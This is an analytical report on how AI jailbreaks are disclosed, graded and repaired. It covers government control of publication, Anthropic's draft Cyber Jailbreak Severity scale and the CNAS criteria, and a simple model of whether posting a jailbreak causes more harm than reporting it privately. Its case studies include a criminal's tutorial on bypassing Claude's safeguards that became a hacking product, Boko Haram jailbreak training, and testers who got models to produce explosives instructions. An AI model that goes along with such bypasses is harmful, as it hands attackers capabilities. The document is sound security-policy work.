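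The least developed part of the plan is official control over publication. CNAS says that the process should "authorize public disclosure in a manner that minimizes security risk" but doesn't say whether a tester must wait for permission, how long officials may withhold it or what happens to someone who publishes anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would notify the government but still let the tester publish a general account after a limited embargo. CNAS sets no such limit. Officials may have good reasons to keep a weapons jailbreak secret for longer than 90 days, but they may also want to hide their own slow response. The NSA spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, so it might prefer to keep some jailbreaks secret for its own use.

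A deadline would deal with much of this. Officials could hold back the exact prompt and any dangerous output for as long as they stayed dangerous. After a fixed period, the tester could say that she had found a jailbreak, which company's model it affected and how long the repair took.

### Whether a harsh response keeps people quiet

Most of the security experts who objected in June were worried about their tools. They feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

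The suspension could also make people less willing to report what they know. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own product now has to consider that it may lose the product if it tells officials. An outside tester who reports a jailbreak to get it fixed may likewise see the whole model withdrawn. Pliny withheld a jailbreak in July, citing fear of more bans. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

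An unpredictable government can also encourage exaggerated reports. If officials might pull a model from the market within a day of a phone call, companies have a reason to overstate the flaws in a competitor's product. Nobody has shown that any of the callers in June did this, but officials should at least test such claims before acting.

Later events made the government's standard harder to guess. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. They lifted that restriction in July. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were far more serious than the narrow one Anthropic described, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the model OpenAI's flagship in August. There may be good reasons for the difference in treatment, but a tester deciding whether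 to report her own jailbreak has no way of knowing them.

The usual reply, that a standing process would remove the fear, is convincing for minor jailbreaks but less so for the worst ones, which officials most need to hear about. If testers and developers knew that a narrow finding leads to a patch, they would have much less reason to hide one. But cutting off public access remains among CNAS's options, and CNAS says that its process "would not make decisions for the government", so someone with a universal jailbreak would still know that reporting it might lead to a ban. It would help to guarantee the developer a fixed time for repairs, unless attackers were already using the jailbreak, and to publish the reasons for any ban afterwards.

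### What the government has built

The executive order of 2 June also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Under the order, the Treasury is to work with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and get patches to the people who need them. Axios wrote in June that the clearinghouse would "likely triage reports about jailbreaks", and Anthropic promised to take part in it. But the order mentions only software vulnerabilities. That covers a flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software, though it doesn't obviously cover one in the model's own safeguards.

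The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in July and said that vulnerability reports had already begun to arrive. The announcement did not mention jailbreaks. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the platform collects reports generated with AI and sends selected ones to VINCE, the CERT/CC system that also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not published guidance on how companies could take part or how it would protect their submissions.

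Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted that Gold Eagle could do even its stated job. Stamos thought private companies were already doing this work well and the government should restaff CISA instead. Moussouris was more hopeful about what a well-run clearinghouse could do, but said that researchers trust CERT/CC and CISA after decades of working with them, and that the Treasury has no such relationships.

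CNAS wanted CAISI to help run the process for jailbreaks, but CAISI is in a weak position. *Policy Pulse* reported in July that CAISI had lost its third director in six months and that the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle. Officials have also said they can't staff a permanent search for jailbreaks across every commercial product, according to Gadget Review, which cites the Washington Examiner. They expect Anthropic to test its own models, patch what it finds and tell them about it. That leaves the first judgment with the developer, which is what supporters of a government role wanted to avoid.

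As of December 2026, the US government has announced no standing process of the kind CNAS described. Anthropic has its own arrangement with officials, and it has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others so that companies and governments can at least discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. A tester without connections in Washington can go to CERT/CC, which is federally funded. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025), a notice about jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models. However, Moussouris says that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for the reports Gold Eagle will send it, and without more money some could wait for months.

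## How to judge the danger of a particular jailbreak

An office that receives more jailbreak reports than its analysts can read has to decide which ones to read first, and anyone who wants to restrict what testers publish has to decide which jailbreaks to restrict. The dispute is about jailbreaks that fall between a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, which hardly anybody thinks should stay secret, and a prompt for making nerve agents, which hardly anybody wants posted on X.

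When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has had one for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. On 26 June, CNAS proposed four criteria for judging the severity of jailbreaks. Four days later Anthropic proposed four of its own, and in early July it expanded them into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

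### Getting past the safety margin

A person can get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous, because developers block more than they need to. Anthropic, for example, deliberately blocks a band of mostly harmless requests, called the safety margin. This margin is like the rope a museum hangs in front of a painting. A visitor who steps over the rope has broken a rule, and a guard will respond, but the visitor hasn't damaged the painting.

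Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, help both about equally. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to favor defenders. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two groups, and as a safety margin they also block a large share of the low-risk requests and some of the benign ones.

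Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which only reach into the margin. At the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. That classification is mostly convincing for the jailbreak Amazon found, but Amazon's researchers also obtained exploit code, which is on Anthropic's own high-risk list.

The margin of requests blocked as a precaution also depends on who is asking. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives approved security professionals classifiers that block less, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A request that requires a jailbreak on an ordinary account may be allowed on theirs. So a tester who announces a jailbreak that only got into this margin is right that the safeguard was bypassed, but may mislead readers about the danger. A company that sets a wide margin is likely to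 see many such announcements.

Some tricks that people call jailbreaks don't count. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing it. The text that Pliny presented as Fable 5's internal instructions would therefore add nothing to a severity score, even if genuine. Anthropic's cyber classifiers also don't cover fraud, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers block some of this.

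### The four axes

The CJS scale grades a jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: nothing that existing tools don't already offer | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
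| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

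Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain is about hacking, and a jailbreak scores high if it helps people who are already good hackers. Ease of weaponization is about using language models. If a jailbreak takes an expert prompter an afternoon to run but produces something a first-rate hacker couldn't have written, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

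The quality of the answers also matters. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker must already be an expert to pick them out, so Anthropic rates the capability gain lower. Lenient grading can make a jailbreak seem much more effective than it is. *JADES* (2025) presents a grading method that splits a harmful question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each. It regraded five well-known attacks on four older models and found that earlier grading had substantially overstated their success. For one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell from 93 to 69 percent.

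Measuring a jailbreak's breadth by degrees is better than marking it pass or fail. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would make a model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed all ten, so Anthropic recorded no universal jailbreak. Under that rule, a jailbreak that worked on nine questions would have counted the same as one that worked on none.

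### From four scores to one level

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a CJS-4 is far more than twice as bad as a CJS-2. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of attacking a website's database, is a CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

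The SQL example also shows why the grader stops if the capability gain is zero. The demonstration is easy to find and presumably easy to use, so it would otherwise score points on other axes and receive a fairly high total, even though any student can look it up.

The total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising it if a fix is unlikely soon, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones, or if a single output is very dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The last reason compensates for a weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak that gives experts extraordinary help could get a lower total than a mediocre one that is broad, easy and public, if the first works on only one target, takes a lot of work and is known only to one discreet person.

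The ban on lowering the level makes sense for a company that grades its own product, since it stops the company from downgrading a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 after bad press. But the company still chooses the four scores. It could play down a finding by giving it a zero for capability gain, which makes the other three scores irrelevant.

### The same jailbreak, kept quiet and then posted

Suppose a network engineer in Tallinn finds a prompt that gets a model to uncover serious flaws in home router software. No scanner or other available model can find these flaws. The prompt works on routers from six manufacturers, but it takes a dozen attempts to get a usable attack. She reports it to the developer, which knows and trusts her, and tells nobody else. Five weeks later, tired of waiting, she posts the exact prompt on X.

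| Axis | While she keeps it confidential | After she posts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because even experts couldn't get this from existing tools | 4 |
| Breadth | Above 0, because it works on several makes of router | Unchanged |
| Ease of weaponization | Middling, because it takes a dozen attempts | Unchanged, because this axis already assumes that the attacker has the prompt |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

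Posting a jailbreak publicly doesn't make the model more capable, but it raises the jailbreak's total score by as much as the discoverability axis allows, which may well be enough to move it up a level. The scale measures only danger, so the score doesn't go down if the post lets other people check the claim or speeds up the repair.

This can give testers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. Anthropic wants to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, and it promises to start on preliminary fixes for the worst ones, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If a higher severity level means a faster repair, an impatient tester can speed up the repair by posting the prompt. A developer could remove this incentive by basing its repair deadlines only on capability gain and breadth.

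The zero for confidentiality is also too lenient. A technique could qualify for the full score because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and also for a zero because the only person known to have found it is a trusted reporter who keeps it quiet. It's unclear from the draft which rule takes precedence. The full score would be safer, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding the same technique.

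Anyone deciding whether she may publish should look at the difference between the two columns, not either total. If the prompt has been on forums for months, posting it again changes little. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is a CJS-0 in both columns and there is no obvious security reason to keep it secret. In the engineer's case the difference is large, but nearly all of it comes from the prompt, which she could have left out of her post.

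### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging software Log4j that came to light in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw that month, the capability gain would have been large, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today would be a CJS-0, with zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects it.

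Snyk, a software security company, notes that Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible. That score rates the flaw in the software, which is as dangerous as ever to an unpatched server. The CJS scale can give a different rating without contradiction because it rates what the jailbreak adds.

In cybersecurity, the baseline changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, work that would take human professionals days. According to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, and no model could finish any of them before April 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says more generally that today's advanced capabilities may later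 become "commonplace defensive practice."

A severity grade needs a date because a jailbreak can become less dangerous even if nobody fixes it. A jailbreak that deserves a CJS-3 in spring may be a CJS-0 by winter because a free model can now do the same work without a jailbreak. There is then much less reason to keep the jailbreak secret, which is an argument against confidentiality agreements that never expire.

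The rating also depends on which tools count as existing ones, and Anthropic includes other publicly available AI models. If one company releases a powerful model with hardly any safeguards, the rated danger of jailbreaking its more careful competitors' models can drop to zero. The lower rating is correct in that an attacker would just use the less protected model, but it also lets every developer excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to another developer's.

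The draft doesn't specify whether a competitor's model counts as an existing tool if it also needs a jailbreak. Suppose one prompt works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If each company treats the other two companies' models as existing tools, all three can report a capability gain of zero, while an attacker has three dangerous models to choose from. Counting only what other tools can do without a jailbreak would be better.

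The bug bounty company 0DIN rates a jailbreak as worse if it works on several companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10, of which 25 percent depends on the share of tested vendors affected, 15 percent on the share of tested models affected, 30 percent on how flexible the jailbreak is across subjects, and 30 percent on how dangerous the answers are. If 0DIN tested a jailbreak on ten models from five vendors and it worked on only one model, then even with full marks for flexibility and danger it would score 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. That may suit a company ranking techniques, but it would understate the danger of a jailbreak that works only on the one model with a capability no other model has.

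### How the CNAS criteria differ

CNAS would grade jailbreaks of every kind, including those that help with biological or chemical weapons. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's but don't match them exactly.

| What the grader wants to know | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from minor or already available help to severe harm that was otherwise out of reach |
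| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| How long does it keep working? | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a long conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent |
| How many people can use it? | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

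Depth is a useful addition. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, so a jailbreak that stops working after one answer is much less dangerous than one that lasts through a whole operation. CNAS cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which reported that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. An attacker would gain a great deal in those days, but the CJS scale has no axis that would directly record it. (Anthropic does say that a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of an attack.)

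Diffusion is also more helpful to a tester deciding how much to reveal, because CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the prompt. Anthropic's axis treats a technique as either public or not, though Mitchell reports that it has a middle score for techniques testers can find with a standard amount of effort.

CNAS doesn't assign points on its axes or give a rule for combining them. Two officials could therefore agree that a jailbreak is universal, shallow, moderately dangerous and known to one team, and still disagree about whether to take the model offline. Neither proposal sets a threshold above which a tester should keep quiet about a jailbreak.

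### Who should do the grading

Different people can judge different axes. Anyone with the prompt can measure how many tasks it works on and how many tries it takes. The developer can check its records to see whether other users have found it. Judging capability gain requires someone who knows the field and can run the same tasks on other models, and developers and their critics are most likely to disagree on this axis.

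Anthropic drafted the CJS scale with help from several of the companies that would be judged by it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that this will hurt the scale's credibility and favors having an outside body run it, such as OWASP, a software security organization. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws, called AIVSS. The article's writer is a founding member of that project, alongside people from Anthropic, Google and the US government. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the grading, which would make it independent of the developers but still leave it open to political influence.

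As a compromise, the developer could score three of the axes and an outside specialist could score capability gain. If the gain is zero, the specialist may need only an afternoon to show that an ordinary model can do the same task.

Even a fair grader can't fully judge a jailbreak's danger from the jailbreak alone. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that measures of capability miss the practical conditions of an attack and the damage it would do. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and a model that controls a company's live systems, and is much worse in the second case. The article points out that CVSS had the same problem. It cites research finding that organizations that used CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix did no better than if they had picked at random, and says that the US cybersecurity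 agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS.

In late November 2026 Anthropic still called the CJS scale an early draft, and no government or other developer appears to have adopted it.

### Harms that are not new capabilities

Anthropic designed its draft scale for cyberattacks, so it understandably fits other harms badly, but developers and officials may be tempted to apply it to those harms anyway. Both the scale and the CNAS axis for what a jailbreak unlocks rely on the idea of capability gain, which works poorly for much of what the public complains about.

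If a certain wording gets a chatbot to encourage a teenager to starve herself, the capability gain is zero, because websites have offered such encouragement for years. The jailbreak would therefore count as informational, even though her parents would want it fixed that night. Capability gain is even less suited to judging bias. When a model rates the same job application lower under a different name, nobody is attacking anything, and the person it harms may never have used the model.

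A zero is often the right score in these cases for deciding what people may publish. An applicant who posts two ratings of the same résumé, or a mother who posts the messages her daughter received, gives abusers nothing they can use, so there is no security reason to hold the posts back. A zero is misleading only if the developer also uses it to decide how urgently to fix the problem. MLCommons avoids part of this problem in its benchmark by measuring how much less often a model gives acceptable answers when testers apply known jailbreaks, with a separate result for each kind of hazard. That can reveal a serious weakness in one area that an average would hide, though it rates the model and not the individual jailbreak.

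Using the scale would also lead to the wrong decision about publishing a prompt that makes an image model fake nude photographs of real people. Anthropic's first axis mainly measures how much a jailbreak helps experts, and people skilled with editing software could make such fakes long before AI. The prompt adds little to what they can do, but a great deal to what a fifteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate can do. Anyone deciding whether to post it should consider what it lets an unskilled person do, and to whom.

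## Whether publication helps attackers or brings repairs

A severity grade describes what a jailbreak can do, but a tester deciding whether to post one also needs to consider the effects of posting it. The post would give attackers a method they may not have had, and it would give the developer a reason to block that method. Which effect is larger depends on how much harm attackers can do with the method, how many of them would have found it anyway, and how quickly the developer blocks it.

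### A rough calculation

Suppose a developer would repair a jailbreak Tp days after a public post, or Ts days after a private report. Let q be the share of interested attackers who would have the method without the post. If every attacker does the same harm on each day the jailbreak works, posting leads to less harm than reporting privately when

Tp < q × Ts

If a repair takes 10 days after a public post and 50 days after a private report, posting does less harm only when more than one in five attackers already had the method. If only one in ten had it, posting would give the jailbreak to ten times as many attackers for a fifth of the time, doubling the total harm.

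The calculation assumes that harm builds up day by day, as it does when a criminal uses a model to write scam emails. But a single answer containing a weapons recipe may be enough to cause harm, and the recipe stays useful after the repair, so even a fast repair does little good if everyone who wanted the recipe has already copied it.

Attackers who have another jailbreak that works as well also count toward q. If there are many such attackers, a post adds little danger, but the repair also does little good, because they keep using the jailbreak they have. Rescorla (2005) raised this worry about ordinary software in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, arguing that removing a few flaws may not help if many remain. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found some evidence against it in the operating system OpenBSD, where people reported fewer and fewer flaws in the original code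 over seven and a half years.

The formula also leaves out the prevention of future flaws, which was a large part of Schneier's case for full disclosure. A company that expects embarrassment may test its next product more carefully.

### What happened when people published software flaws

Economists have measured some of these effects for software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. They found that once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

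If that effect is constant over time, a patch that would have taken 50 days takes about 20 after publication. By the formula above, posting immediately would then do less harm only if more than 40 percent of attackers already knew of the flaw. The available estimates are well below that. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent a year.

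These figures measure q only indirectly. The average share of attackers who know a secret flaw can't be higher than the chance that at least one of them knows it, so q was probably below 20 percent for most of these flaws. But criminals don't report what they find, so the true figure could be much higher.

Data on attacks also give reason for caution. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets when finders had disclosed the flaw in full rather than in a limited way.

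Repairs can attract attackers too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used attacks on decoy computers to compare secret, published and patched flaws. When a vendor patched a flaw that the public hadn't known about, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. The developer of a hosted chatbot mostly avoids this problem, because its repair reaches every user at once.

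These results don't justify permanent secrecy either. In the mathematical model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and a body like CERT/CC can get the patch released sooner by shortening the wait before publication. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average when a flaw became public, and by more if no patch was ready.

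The software evidence therefore favors a private report with a deadline, which puts pressure on the vendor before attackers get the method.

### Why AI may be different

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They ask whether attackers would have gotten the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, they ask who has the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and whether it would reach the people who need it.

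The last two questions usually have favorable answers for software, because a programmer can write a patch and send it to everyone. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions instead, and no patch can keep everyone from falling for a convincing imitation of a relative's voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that could help people misuse AI, not about jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak resembles a software vulnerability in that the weakness is in a product its developer controls. But the resulting harm may fall on people who have no defense, such as those near a chemical attack. So the software studies are a better guide to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks than to those that help with weapons.

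It is also unclear how complete a repair can be. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, an MIT Technology Review article, describes how developers use models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red to find attacks automatically and then train new models to resist them. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects that this amounts to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no such list can be complete. Automated testing also weakens the case for publishing, because a developer that can find jailbreaks on its own learns less from a stranger's post.

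But developers can clearly improve some safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes recent gains mainly to companies' targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers, and only slightly to more capable models. Pressure could therefore lead to better safeguards, since a company can choose to invest more.

### How known attackers got past the safeguards

If public jailbreaks were an important source for attackers, they should turn up in developers' reports on misuse. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is the most direct evidence, and it favors the people who publish. Google's analysts found attackers who had copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini, Google's chatbot, with small changes at the end to ask for things like malware, but the attempts failed. However, Google was reporting on its own product and could count only the attempts it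 noticed.

More capable attackers seem to work out their own methods. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic said the group had jailbroken Claude with an approach prepared for this campaign, and it did not trace that approach to a public post.

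Sharing mattered more in a case that Microsoft described in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Members of a group it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services and altered what the services would do. They resold access with detailed instructions for making harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities, and other people used the tools to make such images. This is good evidence that a ready-made tool with instructions can spread abuse to people who couldn't have built it. But the group was selling to customers, so the case is weaker evidence about what happens when a researcher posts a prompt to prove a point.

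#### The tutorial that became a product

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks, had followed his posts on a Russian-language forum. On 31 March Trim posted a tutorial on six ways to get past Claude Opus's safeguards. Another member replied in detail and confirmed that the methods worked.

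On 21 June Trim came back with a product for finding weaknesses in websites. It combined 14 ordinary scanning tools with two AI models, and he advertised that it could scan a site and write a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first 50 testers. He said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4.

This is the clearest known case of a posted jailbreak turning into a criminal product. But Trim had written the tutorial himself, so he presumably didn't need to post it to build the product, although the other member's reply may have helped him. Rules for researchers would have made no difference, because he was a criminal writing for other criminals.

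Trim also said that part of his product came from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5. About ten days earlier, Pliny had posted a text described as Fable 5's internal instructions. Trim could have copied that text, but nothing in Mascellino's article connects the two. Cato argues that knowing a system prompt's exact wording helps an attacker get around each rule. The leak may not have helped much, since Anthropic publishes system prompts itself.

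Nobody has reported a victim of Trim's product, and most of what is known about it comes from his own advertising.

#### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

The reported training in Boko Haram is more worrying because the group wants help with weapons and attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say where the trainers learned the techniques or whether a public prompt has contributed to any attack.

The trainers may well have started with public material, since it is the easiest to find. But a group has more reason to train its members if copied prompts keep failing and members have to learn how to adapt them. Then a general explanation of a technique could be more useful to the group than any single prompt. Withholding exact wording, as many researchers do, would then protect the public less than it seems to.

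No one has shown that a jailbreak posted by a researcher or hobbyist enabled a serious attack in any of these cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but investigators rarely publish where an attacker's prompt came from, and an attacker who copied one from a forum has no reason to tell them.

### A private report, from 2025 to late 2026

In the best-documented case of private reporting, researcher Dave Kuszmar told CERT/CC about a jailbreak that worked on chatbots from at least eight companies. Jacob Liddle reported a second jailbreak that affected seven of the same services. CERT/CC handled both under the number VU#667211.

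| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | CERT/CC notifies Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI |
| 18 March | CERT/CC notifies Meta |
| 27 March | DeepSeek answers |
| 8 April | CERT/CC notifies X, which its notice lists as the vendor of the chatbot Grok |
| 25 April | CERT/CC publishes its notice |
| Before mid-November 2026 | Anthropic marks Kuszmar's reports "resolved", by his account |
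| 14 July 2026 | IEEE Spectrum publishes an article about Kuszmar's findings |
| Mid-November 2026 | Kuszmar tries his jailbreak on Claude again and says that it works |

Most of the companies had 50 days' warning before publication, but X had only 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and had "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". Yet the notice contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture. It records that none had arrived from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Some of these companies may have made repairs without sending a statement, but the notice doesn't show which ones did.

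Kuszmar kept looking for weaknesses. According to a 2026 summary by AInauten News, the IEEE Spectrum article *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* describes several that affected nearly all major models. Kuszmar called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. By then he had found seven jailbreaks while working with people from CERT/CC's parent institute, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report by iGuRu.gr. Two worked on Claude, and he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

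The retest came a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which *AISN #86* dates to 19 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Kuszmar says that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts, that even a basic blocklist would have caught them, and that Anthropic didn't answer his emails.

If he is right, Anthropic may never have fixed the problem. Or it may have fixed it on the models of 2025 and then lost the fix when it trained new ones, since a developer has to teach each new model to resist old attacks. Or Anthropic may have been satisfied that the prompts no longer produced anything dangerous, even if Claude still went along with them. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it disputed Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5.

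Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because "resolved" has no fixed meaning for jailbreaks. A company could at least state which models it had repaired and how often the prompt worked on them before and after the repair. It could also run old jailbreaks against every new model before release, as software companies rerun old tests to check that repaired faults haven't returned.

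The case fits neither side's argument about publication. CERT/CC had published a general description of the weakness nearly nineteen months before the retest, and by Kuszmar's account this didn't lead to a lasting repair. But no one has publicly linked an attack to the description. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own", which may explain both results.

### Reports that went unanswered

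Other testers had trouble reaching anyone. In mid-April 2026 Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, told Anthropic that it had gotten Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce malicious code and instructions for explosives. Hart reports in *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives* that Mindgard followed Anthropic's disclosure policy and wrote to its user safety team. Mindgard received a form reply that began "It looks like you are writing in about a ban on your account" and linked to an appeals form.

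Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says the company pointed out the mistake and asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team. It had heard nothing more when Hart's article appeared in The Verge. Anthropic didn't immediately answer the site's request for comment. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from publicity, but its complaint about the form reply is specific and would be easy for Anthropic to refute if it were false.

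*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a researcher's own account of another report in 2026, describes 94 days without a substantive answer. The researcher tried four of Anthropic's channels in the first week. One reply classified the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and another forwarded it to a security team without naming anyone. The researcher got no reply, not even an automated one, from the address that Anthropic's automated system recommended for safety problems with its models. The researcher says Anthropic released no patch, but it is hard to judge from one person's account whether the finding deserved one.

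Barton-Cooper had no more luck with xAI, which sent only an automated reply to his email in October 2025. About ten months later, he and Gleave publicly described the incident but withheld the prompt. They write that they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to get their findings noticed.

By contrast, when Pliny posted a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 on X, Anthropic reviewed the outputs and disputed the claim within days, as SecurityWeek reported. A journalist's questions and a large audience probably helped prompt that response. Unfortunately, this gives testers a clear reason to post publicly rather than send an email, even though a public rebuttal doesn't repair anything.

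Poor treatment can also lead people who report flaws privately to publish them instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products. They see the case as a warning about what happens when companies make excessive legal threats or break promises to people who report in good faith.

### Reports that led to repairs

Private reports sometimes lead to repairs. Willison (2026) described a paper on a way to make models reveal the reasoning that companies hide from users. The researchers had told the affected companies before publishing, and they wrote that every company had acknowledged the report and that the same attacks no longer worked afterwards. They could then explain the method in detail without readers being able to repeat the attacks.

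That success may be partly due to the subject. Hidden reasoning is valuable to competitors who want to copy a model, and Piao and colleagues had found that companies almost always accept reports about copying. The flaw was also partly in how the companies handled data, and engineers can fix such problems more completely than they can change a model's general tendencies.

Anthropic also blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks, though Amazon had access to the White House and most testers don't.

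Fewer of 0DIN's jailbreaks work on newer Anthropic models, but the decline alone can't show whether private reports, public posts or the company's own testing caused it. Anthropic has said it suspects perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider".

### Models that anyone can download

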